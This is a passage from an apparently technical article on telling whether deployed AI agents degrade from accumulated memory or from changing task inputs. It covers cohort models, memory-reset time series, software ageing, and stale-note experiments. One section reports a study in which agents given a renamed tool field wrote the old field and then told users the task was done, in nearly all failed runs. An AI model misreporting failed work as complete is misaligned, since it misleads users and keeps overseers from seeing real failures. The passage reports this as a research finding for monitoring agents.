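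Consider what this rule does to a company whose new agents always start at 90% and then lose one point a month. Suppose the records cover ten months and ten levels of tenure, and therefore 19 cohorts. A slope across 19 cohorts adds much more to the sum of squares than the same slope across ten months, so the rule keeps the cohort slope small. It gives these results, in points per month:

| | Period | Cohort | Tenure |
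|---|---|---|---|
| If only tenure matters | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| If tickets get harder and cohorts improve | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares | −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.89 |

The method gives the same answer whichever explanation is true. If the company uses identical copies, the answer is nearly right, but the operator could have obtained exactly −1 by setting g to zero. If the company improves its agents with every launch, the method attributes almost all of the decline to memory, which caused none of it.

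Luo's *Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach* (2013) shows that the estimator contains a hidden constraint. Masters and colleagues had used the estimator on US death rates from 1959 to 2009, and found a strong decline across birth cohorts with no clear trend over time. Te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues reanalysed the death rates for women in *The Intrinsic Estimator, Alternative Estimates, and Predictions of Mortality Trends* (2016). They changed only how the software coded the categories, which normally makes no real difference. The cohort differences became small and a strong decline over time appeared, even though both versions predicted exactly the same death rates.

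Masters and colleagues defended the method with simulations in which it recovered the true effects. But they generated the simulated data from the estimator's own results, so the data already satisfied the estimator's constraint. Te Grotenhuis and colleagues point out that any method would pass such a test.

Defenders answer that the cases where the estimator fails are rare in reality. *Ageing and dementia* (2021), a study of England, gives this as a reason for using it. We can't tell from the records whether that is true, because a case where the estimator fails fits them as well as one where it works. Fosse and Winship also quote two of the estimator's developers, Yang and Land, saying that it doesn't aim to estimate the unidentifiable coefficients. Read that way, the estimator describes one convenient solution, which is harmless as long as nobody treats it as the truth.

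Applied researchers often describe these estimates as needing no assumptions. *Spatial-temporal characteristics and prediction of ischemic heart disease burden* (2025) calls them unique and unbiased without external assumptions. *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C* (2026) says they don't depend on arbitrary classical constraints. The proof with m shows that no slope estimate can be unbiased without assumptions, because different slopes can produce records that are identical in every cell. Masters and Powers (2020), in *Clarifying assumptions in age-period-cohort analyses and validating results*, blame much of the wider controversy on researchers who don't state their assumptions or check their results thoroughly.

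Multilevel models have a similar problem. They treat cohorts, for example, as random draws from a distribution centred on zero, which pulls the estimated cohort effects towards zero. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (Luo and Hodges, 2019) shows that when only one variable is treated this way, its slope is forced to exactly zero. The model can shift that slope to the other two variables without losing any fit, so the penalty on large effects sets it to zero.

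Luo and Hodges illustrated this with 54,674 answers to a US survey question about happiness. When they treated cohorts as random, Americans seemed less happy in the most recent decade, and generations seemed to differ little. When they didn't, happiness seemed steady from 1974 to 2014, and younger generations seemed less happy.

Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, tested three automatic methods on artificial data with known slopes, using 13 combinations of rising, falling and flat effects:

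| Method | Cases with the true effects recovered well |
|---|---|
| Random walk, which penalises jumps between neighbouring groups | 10 of 13 |
| Random effects | 4 of 13 |
| Ridge regression, equivalent to the intrinsic estimator | 4 of 13 |

In the failures, the estimated cohort slope was close to zero. The random walk did better partly because of how the test was designed. Matsumoto gave a wavy component to exactly the effects that also had a slope, so the identifiable bends hinted at which effects had slopes. Data from a fleet may not contain that hint. For example, a new model version could raise every later cohort by the same amount without producing any waves.

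Calculating bounds is one way to check these methods. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, fitted a multilevel model to three surveys. Because such a model may push the cohort slope towards zero, they also calculated which combinations of slopes were consistent with the data and a few stated assumptions. An operator could calculate such bounds for a fleet of agents to see how much of the model's estimate came from the software's default.

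### Whether a separate cohort effect makes sense

Luo and Hodges (2019) raise a different objection in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*. They argue that researchers shouldn't look for a separate cohort effect, because the usual model misrepresents what sociologists mean by a cohort. Generations differ because the same event affects people of different ages differently. A recession, for example, may damage the careers of people just leaving school and hardly touch those of people about to retire. On this view, a cohort effect is an interaction between age and period, so Luo and Hodges first estimate average age and period patterns, then look for cohorts that depart from them. They also note that nobody can vary a person's birth year while holding both age and the date constant.

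This objection is weaker for agents when g(e) stands for a model version, because an operator can start two agents on the same day with different versions, so the version has an effect that doesn't depend on the start date. The objection still applies to what agents learn. Suppose the order database fails for a week in month 3. New agents, with almost nothing in memory, might conclude that the database is unreliable and start asking customers for their order details. Older agents have thousands of successful lookups on record and might ignore the failure. The month-3 cohort could then do worse for months, even though it started out identical to the others.

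Cohorts that start as identical copies may still age differently, and separate curves for period, cohort and tenure can't describe that. The comparison within one month is still valid. If the month-3 cohort is 5 points behind new agents on month-6 tickets, its memory accounts for that 5-point gap, though the next cohort may lose less at the same tenure.

A milder departure from the additive model occurs when memory does more harm on some tickets than others, since the model assumes a single figure for the harm. In the invented fleet's replay, the figures for the two months' tickets differed by only 0.4 points. If the difference were larger, the operator could estimate a separate tenure curve for each kind of ticket, as long as every cohort handled enough of each kind.

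## Using memory resets as interruptions in a time series

When an operator resets an agent's memory, its tenure returns to zero but calendar time continues. This allows a single agent's records to separate accumulation effects from input drift, which they otherwise can't do. If the agent's notes were causing failures, its success rate should change at the reset. The rate should continue as before if the cause was harder tickets, because customers will keep sending them.

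In an *interrupted time series* analysis, the analyst fits a trend to the results before a dated event, projects it forward, and compares the projection with the results after the event. Here the event is a memory reset, and the projection estimates how the same agent would have performed in the same weeks without it.

This method has mostly been used in public health. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) apply it to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital records, they estimate that the ban cut admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, by about 11%. The 95% confidence interval was 8% to 14% before they adjusted for seasonal patterns and extra variation in the counts, and 5% to 16% afterward.

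### The regression and the pattern each cause predicts

The usual model, *segmented regression*, fits one straight line before the event and another after it:

y_t = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·D_t + β₃·(t − T)·D_t + ε_t

Here y_t is the success rate in week t, T is the first week after the reset, and D_t is 0 before week T and 1 from then on. β₁ is the weekly trend before the reset. β₂ is the *level change*, the gap in week T between the new line and the projection of the old one. β₃ is the *slope change*, and ε_t is the week's random error.

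The "− T" is easy to leave out. Lopez Bernal and colleagues print the last term as β₃·t·D_t, which makes β₂ the gap between the two lines at week 0 instead of at the reset. Suppose a reset before week 9 raises success by 4.4 points and improves the trend by 0.65 points a week. The fitted β₂ would be 4.4 − 9 × 0.65 = −1.45, and the reset would seem to have done harm. Cruz, Bender and Ombao (2017), in *A Robust Interrupted Time Series Model for Analyzing Complex Healthcare Intervention Data*, also leave the term uncentred, but they add β₃·T back when they calculate the level change.

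Suppose the operator of the invented fleet resets its agents at the end of month 6, when they resolve 71.6% of tickets. The pattern to expect depends on what caused the earlier fall:

| Cause of the earlier fall | Success just after the reset | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Only memory | 84.0% | The tenure curve starts again |
| Only harder tickets | 71.6% | The old decline continues |
| Both, as in the replay | 76.0% | A slower decline that steepens later |

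In the last case the slope changes too. If tickets get harder by a steady 1.6 points a month, the old agents were losing 3.6 points a month by the end, because their memory was lowering their performance by another 2.0. New notes help a little at first, so the agents would lose only 0.8 points in the first month after the reset. The slope then changes by 2.8 points a month, or about 0.65 a week, but only temporarily, since the tenure curve bends down again.

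Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to write down the expected pattern before looking at the results, because trying several patterns and keeping the best one makes them more likely to find an effect that isn't there. Judging the graph by eye is also risky. Savenkov, Wu and Neal (2014), in *Testing for Efficacy in Single-Subject Trials with Intervention Analysis*, cite a review of studies in which agreement between people judging such graphs was only 0.58. They also cite false-positive rates of up to 84% for visual methods.

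### Recoveries that the reset didn't cause

A reset prompted by a bad week can appear to help even if it does nothing. If 20 identical agents each handle 400 tickets a week and resolve 75% on average, the worst of them will score about 71% in a typical week by chance alone. If the operator resets that agent and the reset has no effect, the agent will probably score about 75% the following week, an apparent gain of 4 points caused by *regression to the mean*.

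Using a series of earlier results instead of one reduces this problem less than one might hope. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, notes that interrupted time series have a reputation for controlling it because they use a whole series. But with eight weeks of data before the reset, the last week has a weight of one half in the projection, so a week that was 4 points too low by chance still adds 2 points to the estimated jump. The operator can leave out the week that prompted the reset, and can also look for agents that had an equally bad week and weren't reset. If those agents recovered as well, little of the recovery can be attributed to the reset.

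A jump in scores after a memory reset may have another cause if something else changed on the same day. For example, an operator who pauses an agent for a reset may also install a new model version. If every agent got the new version, scores will also jump for the agents that kept their memory. If only the reset agents got it, the operator can't use their records to tell the two effects apart. A new scoring rule can mislead in the same way, and so can a sudden change in the tickets, such as one caused by a product launch in the week of the reset.

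**The earlier trend wasn't a straight line.** Success might fall from 80% in week 1 to 76% in week 5, then stay there. A line fitted to the first eight weeks slopes down by 0.6 points a week and predicts 74.6% for week 9. If the operator then does a reset that has no effect, the regression still shows a jump of 1.4 points. By week 16, the gap between the results and the projection has grown to 5.6 points. A plot of the errors would reveal the problem, because the errors before the reset follow a curve instead of scattering around the line. Starting the baseline at week 5 would remove the false jump but discard half the baseline data.

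**The effect was gradual.** Customers with open cases may go on quoting what the agent told them before the reset, so some of the old errors will take weeks to disappear. Savenkov and colleagues build on a model from 1975 by the statisticians Box and Tiao, in which the effect in each week after the event is

f_t = ω + δ·f_(t−1)

The effect starts at ω and settles at ω/(1 − δ). With ω = 2 and δ = 0.5, it rises from 2 points to 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. Ordinary segmented regression over eight weeks would estimate a jump of only 2.7 points and an upward change in slope.

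An effect can also begin before the official start of a change. *Assessing Health Care Interventions via an Interrupted Time Series Model* (Cruz, Gillen and colleagues, 2018) studied a new nursing scheme at a hospital where the nurses had joined their units six months before the official start. The same could happen with agents if an engineer deleted the worst notes by hand in the weeks before the reset. Software can search for the date on which the results changed, but it will always return a date and a difference, even if nothing happened. The 2018 paper therefore adds a test of whether there was any change at all. For questions about cause, the 2017 paper suggests it may be better to fix the date in advance or leave out the weeks in doubt.

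### Choosing which agents to reset, and when

Most of these problems shrink if some agents keep their memory while others are reset. Suppose the reset agents jump by 6.0 points and the others rise by 1.6 in the same week. The reset then accounts for 4.4 points, and the other 1.6 comes from something that affected both groups. The comparison agents must handle similar tickets, be of similar age, and not share a memory store with the reset agents.

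The operator should choose which agents to reset at random. If managers choose, they will tend to pick agents that are doing badly, and regression to the mean will again be confused with the effect of the reset. Randomizing the reset dates is even better, because each agent then serves as a comparison for the others until it is reset. An outage or a product launch could then imitate the effect of a reset only if it followed the same random schedule.

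Random dates also allow a test that needs no model of the errors. Suppose the operator resets six agents in six different weeks, choosing one of the 720 possible orders at random. The analyst calculates the average jump for the real order, then recalculates it from the same data for each of the other 719. If resets make no difference, the real order has a 5% chance of being among the 36 with the largest jumps, even if neighbouring weeks resemble each other.

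Repeated resets help when there are only one or two agents. Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe designs that introduce a treatment and later withdraw it to see whether the effect reverses. An operator could save a snapshot of the agent's memory, run the agent with empty memory for six weeks, and then restore the snapshot. If success rises at the reset and falls again at the restoration, any other cause would have to have started and stopped on those same two dates. However, the restored memory will be six weeks out of date, which could exaggerate the fall.

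Resetting agents at different ages shows how the effect of memory builds up. In the invented fleet, a reset in the second month would lower success by 0.8 points, while one in the sixth would raise it by 4.4.

**Clearing one store at a time** can show which part of the memory does the harm. Imagine a company whose agents keep general lessons in one store and customer records in another. It assigns its agents at random to four groups:

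| Stores cleared | Success after the reset |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Lessons only | 77% |
| Customer records only | 67% |
| Both | 72% |

A full reset has no net effect here because the lessons lower the agents' performance by 5 points and the customer records raise it by 5. The company should therefore delete the lessons and keep the records. It should also watch whether the lessons come back, since an agent can write the same faulty rule again from history left in place.

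### How large a jump the data can reveal

Let σ be the standard deviation of a week's success rate around its line. For an agent that handles 400 tickets a week and resolves about 75% of them,

σ = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 2.2 percentage points

With n weeks on each side of the reset, both slopes estimated and independent errors, the standard error of the level change is

SE = σ · √( 2/n + 3(n + 1)/(n(n − 1)) + 3(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) )

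For eight weeks on each side, the square root is 1.01, so the standard error is also about 2.2 points. Sixteen weeks of data therefore measure the jump no more precisely than one week measures the success rate, because the slopes have to be estimated too. If the operator could be sure that there was no trend, the standard error would be 1.1 points, but that assumption is unsafe when the fleet's tickets are getting harder and its memory is ageing.

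A real jump of 4 points, slightly smaller than the invented fleet's, would reach significance at the 5% level less than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detection in one agent, the jump would have to be about 6 points. Other designs compare as follows:

| Design | Standard error | Chance of detecting 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 8 weeks each side | 2.2 | 45% |
| One agent, 16 weeks each side | 1.5 | 74% |
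| One agent, 8 weeks each side, autocorrelation 0.4 | 2.5 | 35% |
| Three agents, 8 weeks each side | 1.3 | 89% |
| Ten agents, 8 weeks each side | 0.7 | over 99% |
| Ten agents with shared weekly shocks | 1.7 | 67% |
| The same, with ten unreset agents for comparison | 1.0 | 98% |

Pooling data from three agents helps more than doubling the number of weeks does. A longer series also reaches further back, to a period when the trend may have been different.

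The gain from pooling has a limit if all the resets happen on one day. The last two rows assume that shocks, such as an outage or a difficult batch of tickets, move every agent's weekly rate up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Adding agents doesn't average this out, so the standard error would stay at about 1.5 points even with a thousand agents. Comparison agents remove the problem because the same shocks affect them.

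Resets may also help some agents more than others. The operator can fit the regression to each agent and then combine the estimates by meta-analysis. *Evaluation of statistical methods used to meta‐analyse results from interrupted time series* (Korevaar, Turner and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach in simulations. A *random-effects* meta-analysis allows for true differences between agents. If the true jumps had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error in the table's last row would rise from 1.0 to 1.4.

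*Autocorrelation* means that errors in neighbouring weeks resemble each other, for instance because a run of difficult cases lasts three weeks. The table's figure of 0.4 is the correlation between one week's error and the next, and it raises the standard error only moderately if the weekly spread stays the same. In practice the spread will probably grow too. Chance differences in which tickets arrive are independent from week to week, so any autocorrelation must come from another disturbance, which adds to the spread.

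The greater danger is that the analyst won't notice the autocorrelation. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated 800 combinations of effect size, series length and autocorrelation, with 10,000 datasets for each. Every method estimated the level and slope changes correctly on average but underestimated the autocorrelation, so the confidence intervals were generally too narrow. The Durbin-Watson test, the usual check for autocorrelation, often missed it unless the series was long and the autocorrelation strong. Turner and colleagues recommend ordinary regression for series of fewer than 12 points and restricted maximum likelihood for longer ones. Among the series they had reanalysed from published studies, the median autocorrelation was 0.2, and a quarter had 0.6 or more.

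Linden found similar power in simulations. With 20 periods and an autocorrelation of 0.5, a level change had to be three times the standard deviation of the random disturbances to have an 80% chance of detection. The formula above gives about 2.5 times without autocorrelation. Series of ten periods gave unreliable results throughout.

Slope changes are harder to detect in short series. Islam and Heiny (2020), in *A Robust Statistical method to Estimate the Intervention Effect with Longitudinal Data*, simulated eight observations on each side. A slope change of 0.3 standard deviations per period reached significance only 24% of the time. For this agent, that change would be the 0.65 points a week expected in the invented fleet. An operator with one agent therefore can't rely on the slope to confirm a doubtful jump.

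### When nothing seems to change

A reset with no visible effect doesn't rule out an effect of accumulated memory. If one agent's estimated jump is zero with a standard error of 2.2 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.3 to +4.3. A true jump of 4 points would still fit the data, and the invented fleet's 4.4 points would fall just outside the interval. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* points out that a non-significant result from an underpowered study isn't evidence of no effect, and that few published studies of this kind discuss their power.

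Even a precise estimate may hide a harmful memory, as in the company whose good and bad stores cancelled out. An agent can also relearn its mistakes quickly. If it writes the same faulty lesson again after only 100 tickets, the benefit of the reset might last two days and barely show in a weekly average. Daily figures for the first week would help.

Some effects of the agent's accumulated memory can survive a reset because they exist outside that memory. The agent may have saved a reply template with the wrong refund limit in a shared folder, or copied a bad lesson into a store that other agents use. Customers who learned to ask for a human straight away may keep doing so.

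Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, reports a small experiment on incomplete reversal. An agent based on GPT-4.1 mini began with a written self-description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that asked for short, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories while users praised speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored the answers to five tasks, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract, for how strongly they showed the decisive style:

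| Condition | Score for decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

So about two thirds of the shift remained after the reset. This is a good example of a partial reset that leaves the cause of a shift in place, though Tallam calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model family and five tasks. The users had told the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so it may just have been following stored requests, which is a simpler explanation than lasting damage from the edited description. A group that received the same requests under the original description would have tested this. Tallam also didn't test deleting the memories,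 so the experiment doesn't show whether a full reset would have restored the original behaviour.

### Ageing and scheduled restarts in older software

Long before language models, engineers saw a version of this problem in programs that run for months. These programs can slow down or crash because they fail to release memory or accumulate small errors. Engineers call this *software ageing*. The remedy, *rejuvenation*, is to stop the program, clean up its internal state and restart it. In *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova mention a fatal failure of the Patriot missile system that a restart after every eight hours of running could have prevented.

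A busy server also slows down, so researchers had to separate ageing from workload. Vaidyanathan and Trivedi (1999), in *Measurement-based model for estimation of resource exhaustion in operational software systems*, built a model that included the workload, which they observed earlier estimates had ignored. Trivedi and colleagues describe the results for one Unix computer. They sorted more than three months of measurements into eight kinds of workload and estimated how fast the computer used up its swap space, the disk space that stands in for memory, under each. The rate ranged from zero to 119 kilobytes every ten minutes. Including the workload reduced the estimate of how long the swap space would last to 454 days, from 2,276 days based on elapsed time alone. Failures came much sooner than the estimate based on elapsed time, and even including the workload didn't fully explain when they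 happened.

Trivedi and colleagues also let ageing depend on time spent working instead of time since the last restart, because an idle program probably doesn't age. Time spent working corresponds to an agent's dose, and time since the last restart to its tenure. Which one they used changed the predicted losses considerably in their calculations.

Another approach was to hold the workload fixed. Grottke, Li and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server*, sent a server 400 artificial requests a second, slightly more than it could handle, for 25 days. Its response time rose by 0.06 milliseconds an hour, an increase that a heavier workload can't explain.

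Their data also contained unplanned resets. Used swap space dropped abruptly once a week, and the team traced the drops to a routine job that archived the server's logs and restarted its worker processes early on Sunday mornings. An agent's software may contain similar jobs, such as a weekly clean-up that condenses notes. If the operator doesn't log these jobs, their effects could be mistaken for a weekly pattern in the tickets, and the effect of a planned reset on the same day of the week would be hard to distinguish from theirs.

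Some experiments insert a pause between the heavy workload and the restart. If the system recovers during the pause, it was only overloaded, and if it recovers only after the restart, it had aged. Yazvinskyi, Bogatinovski and colleagues (2024), in *On Software Ageing Indicators in OpenStack*, adapted this procedure for software that runs private clouds. They dropped the pause, because response times can't be measured on an idle system, and added an hour of work after the restart to measure how far performance recovered. They expected only a partial recovery, since reinstalling the cloud software leaves the operating system and other layers beneath it aged. Clearing an agent's notes but leaving its shared files is a similarly partial reset.

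Changes in workload still make automatic detection difficult. In *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift*, Moura, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise ageing in a database server under a light load. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.9996 on that load but 0.77 on a medium one. Retraining the classifier whenever ADWIN detected a change kept the score above 0.93 in every scenario. But retraining requires labels marking when the server was ageing, which the team generated by counting any sustained growth in memory use as ageing. That rule would be unreliable for an agent, because the notes that make its memory grow may be helping it.

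That difference also affects how often to reset. The web server that Grottke and colleagues studied can replace each worker process after a set number of requests, which is a reset by dose. Replacing processes after every 250 requests gave them a clean state and lowered the server's capacity only slightly, from 390 requests a second to 370. But an agent that loses its notes every 250 tickets might never keep them long enough to benefit.

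## When accumulated state and task inputs affect each other

In the invented fleet's replay, memory did nearly as much harm on month-1 tickets as on month-6 tickets, so the operator can report one effect for memory and another for harder tickets. The two effects may not be separable for other agents. The effect of memory can depend almost entirely on what has changed outside the agent, and an agent can change which tasks people bring to it.

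### Notes that were right when the agent wrote them

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the friend who has a certain phone number. The agent finds the matching payment account, sends the money and saves the account in its notes. Later the number passes to another contact. If the user then asks for a second payment to that number, the agent will pay the wrong person if it relies on its note.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, ran 700 tasks of this general kind in simulated payment, phone, email and music apps. An agent attempted each task six times. In half of the runs, the data behind the task changed after the third attempt, and nothing told the agent. Over the last three attempts, the success rates were:

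| | Data unchanged | Data changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| With memory | 83.4% | 18.4% |

Memory raised success by 11.0 points while the data stayed the same, but lowered it by 50.5 points after the data changed. The same change lowered success by only 3.5 points for an agent without memory. Removing either the memory or the data change therefore prevents the collapse.

Any percentage of the collapse attributed to memory is a convention. Success falls by 54.0 points between the top-left and bottom-right cells. If we add memory first, memory contributes +11.0 points and the change in the data −65.0. If we change the data first, that change contributes −3.5 points and memory −50.5. Kitagawa's averaging rule splits the interaction in half, which assigns about 20 points of the fall to memory and 34 to the change in the data. But the interaction is −61.5 points, larger than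 the whole fall, and any other split would fit the four numbers equally well.

The convention can also lead to the wrong repair. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models a task with a tool whose numbers had changed meaning without notice. For instance, priority 4 had changed from the lowest priority to the highest. The documentation gave only the range of allowed numbers. Agents with no experience of the tool succeeded 63% of the time, those with valid experience 100%, and those with outdated experience 23%.

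The team ran every change in both directions, so on average the change made no difference to agents without experience. Of the 40-point drop from 63% to 23%, the averaging rule therefore assigns 38.5 points to the change in the tool and only 1.5 to experience, even though deleting the experience would recover all 40.

Agents often repeated an outdated call even after receiving the new interface definition. In one case, a calendar tool's "attendees" field had been renamed "guests". The agent received a definition listing "guests", wrote "attendees" anyway, and told the user it had scheduled the event. The calendar stored an event with no participants. When the documentation was complete, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done, so an operator who relied on agents' reports would have seen almost no decline.

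The failure also grew with the number of earlier tasks. Comparing agents with different doses would show more harm at higher doses, but none of that harm would have occurred if the tool had not changed.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of reversal in a simpler setting, using streams of 160 tasks in which the tool that had worked for a kind of task later became the wrong one. During the reversal, a system that kept every stored record active succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for one with no memory. A repeat of the test with real files gave 20.3% and 29.8%. The system with memory did well while the stored facts still held. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions in these tests, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how much harm to expect in a deployed agent.

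Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition for memory to be worse than none:

ξ · η > b

Here ξ is the probability that an outdated note reaches the agent, η is the probability that the agent then follows it, and b is what memory would add to the success rate without the outdated notes. Suppose a note with an old refund limit reaches the agent on 30% of a company's tickets, and the agent follows it half the time. If the agent would otherwise have got those tickets right, the success rate falls by 15 points. If memory without the old limit would add 11 points, the net effect is −4 points. If the company returned to its old refund limit, the same notes would become useful again.

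In such cases the operator should report the effect of memory separately under today's conditions and under the old ones. The first number shows what a reset would do now, at least until the agent writes new notes.

A reset may not be the best repair, though. Ren and Zhang also tested an agent that checked the facts behind each note against the live data before using it. The agent succeeded on 80.7% of attempts with unchanged data and 70.6% with changed data. It kept most of the benefit of memory and avoided most of the harm, even though the data changed just as much.

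Correcting an outdated fact can leave some of the harm, because the agent may have already drawn conclusions from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), accuracy was 90.7% when the fact was correct but an old conclusion remained, and 99.6% once that conclusion was gone. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated one of the same length gave 99.1%, so the extra text did not explain the lower accuracy.

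*Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out that finding an outdated note in a failed ticket doesn't prove that the note caused the failure. To check whether it did, the operator still has to rerun the ticket without the note.

### Tasks that change because of the agent

As customers learn what an agent can do, they may give harder work to an agent they trust and stop asking for things it gets wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a shift in data *endogenous* if the deployed system causes it, and *exogenous* if it comes from outside, like the ageing of a population.

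Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish drift caused by a model's own predictions from drift with other causes, according to *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes temporarily replacing the model's predictions with a fixed pattern that switches at regular intervals. If the inputs shift in step with the switches, the predictions are influencing them. In simulations, the test gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs without such influence. A company can't deliberately give customers wrong answers to test whether they return, but it can randomly assign customers to agents with and without memory and compare their later requests.

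Some evidence suggests that people use models differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work. For each additional year since sign-up, the schooling needed to understand a user's requests rose by almost a year.

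Long-standing users brought harder work, but they were also about 5 points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and 4 after further adjustments for model, country and type of use.

They are also different people, however. Programmers may have signed up earlier than others, and anyone who tried Claude a year ago and gave up is missing from the data. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The result also suggests a further source of confusion when monitoring an agent, because if customers get better at phrasing requests, the agent's success rate can rise with tenure even when its memory contributes nothing.

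Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found a similar pattern in its coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. None of this shows that an agent's memory caused the change, but it makes the path in this diagram plausible:

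```
accumulated state ─────────────────→ success
        │                               ↑
        └─────→ task inputs ────────────┘
                     ↑
              outside changes
```

The *total effect* of memory includes every path from accumulated state to success, while the *direct effect* includes only the top arrow, with the task inputs held fixed. The accumulation effect is a direct effect because we measure it by comparing agents on the same tasks.

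The two can have opposite signs. Suppose two companies each divide their new customers at random. Half always deal with agents that keep their memory, and the other half with agents whose memory the software clears after every ticket. After six months, the results are:

| | No memory, either company | With memory, company A | With memory, company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hard tasks | 20% | 50% | 5% |
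| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Success on hard tasks | 60% | 64% | 30% |
| Overall success | 84.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |

At company A, memory makes the agents better at both easy and hard tasks. Customers notice and give them harder tasks, so the overall success rate falls by 6.0 points. At company B, bad notes make the agents much worse at hard tasks. Customers take those tasks elsewhere, so the overall success rate rises by 3.0 points.

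Adjusting for difficulty gives the direct effect. On the tasks that the group without memory received, company A's agents with memory would succeed 86.4% of the time, a gain of 2.4 points. Company B's would succeed 78.0% of the time, a loss of 6.0 points.

At company A, adjusting for task difficulty leaves out an 8.4-point drop in success that memory caused by changing what customers asked for. If customers brought harder work because they trusted the agents, leaving out the drop does no harm, since it isn't a sign of worse work. But the same figures could arise if the agents had used their notes to make promises they couldn't keep, and the extra hard tasks were complaints about those promises. The drop would then be harm caused by memory, but an operator who adjusted for difficulty would report a small benefit.

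The operator should therefore read some of the new hard tickets to find out why customers sent them. Counting completed work also helps. Company A's agents with memory resolve 32 hard tasks in every 100 tickets, compared with 12 for the agents without memory. Company B's resolve only 1.5, a large drop that the operator would miss by looking only at the rising success rate.

Adjusting for task difficulty can also create a false difference. Suppose experts bring hard tasks to any agent and describe them clearly, while beginners bring hard tasks only to agents they have come to trust. Agents without memory then get hard tasks only from experts, while agents with memory also get some from beginners, whose vague descriptions lead to more failures. The agents with memory will do worse on hard tasks even if their memory has no direct effect on performance.

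Random assignment avoids this, but its timing determines which effect it measures. If the company assigns customers once and keeps them in their groups for six months, the difference in overall success between the groups at the end is the total effect. To measure the direct effect in month 6, the company can replay the same tickets with both kinds of agent, or assign a new random set of customers that month and compare their results before they adapt.

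### Work the agent left behind

A coding agent's next task often starts from code that the agent wrote last week. That code is neither a note in its memory nor an outside request. Similarly, a customer might ask a support agent in month 6 about a refund it promised in month 5.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark also known as EvoClaw, tests agents on a series of dependent software development tasks. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when agents had to build on their own code. The agents carried forward the history of their earlier work as well as the code, so the result doesn't show which of the two caused the drop.

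Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of accumulated code in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They ran each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Every task began in a new session with no conversation history. Over 1,996 pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both versions started from identical code, agents solved 1.8 points more in the own-code condition, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the later loss.

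The team then split the pairs by whether the agent's code still passed the tests from earlier tasks. In the 68% of cases where it failed at least one, the loss on the new task was 7.6 points. In the remaining cases the loss was 1.4 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from faults the agent left behind, not from code that is harder to work with.

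Their split helps find where the harm comes from, but it would understate the harm if used to measure it. An operator might reasonably regard a task that starts from broken code as harder, and so compare only tasks that start from working code. That comparison would miss almost all the harm from the agent's earlier work, because that work does harm mainly by leaving broken code for later tasks.

The operator should decide where accumulated state ends before looking at the results. One way is to list everything the agent can write to and say, for each item, whether the comparison will hold it fixed. For a coding agent with notes, the choices might be:

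| Comparison | Notes | Code | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the notes | Aged or empty | Agent's in both | Effect of the notes, given the code |
| Replace the code | Empty in both | Agent's or developers' | Effect of the code |
| Replace both | Aged or empty | Agent's or developers' | Effect of everything the agent left |

The comparison in the first row is relevant to an operator considering a reset, since a reset would leave the code in place. A company deciding whether the agent has been worth using needs the comparison in the last row.

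For support agents, the operator can mark every ticket that refers to an agent's earlier work and report results with and without those tickets. In the invented fleet, fresh agents did 8.0 points worse on month-6 tickets than on month-1 tickets, and this drop was attributed to harder tickets in the replay. If some of the month-6 tickets were complaints about the aged agents' mistakes, the aged agents caused part of the drop. The operator can't detect this from a replay alone, because the fresh and aged agents receive the same complaints.

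### Old agents as survivors

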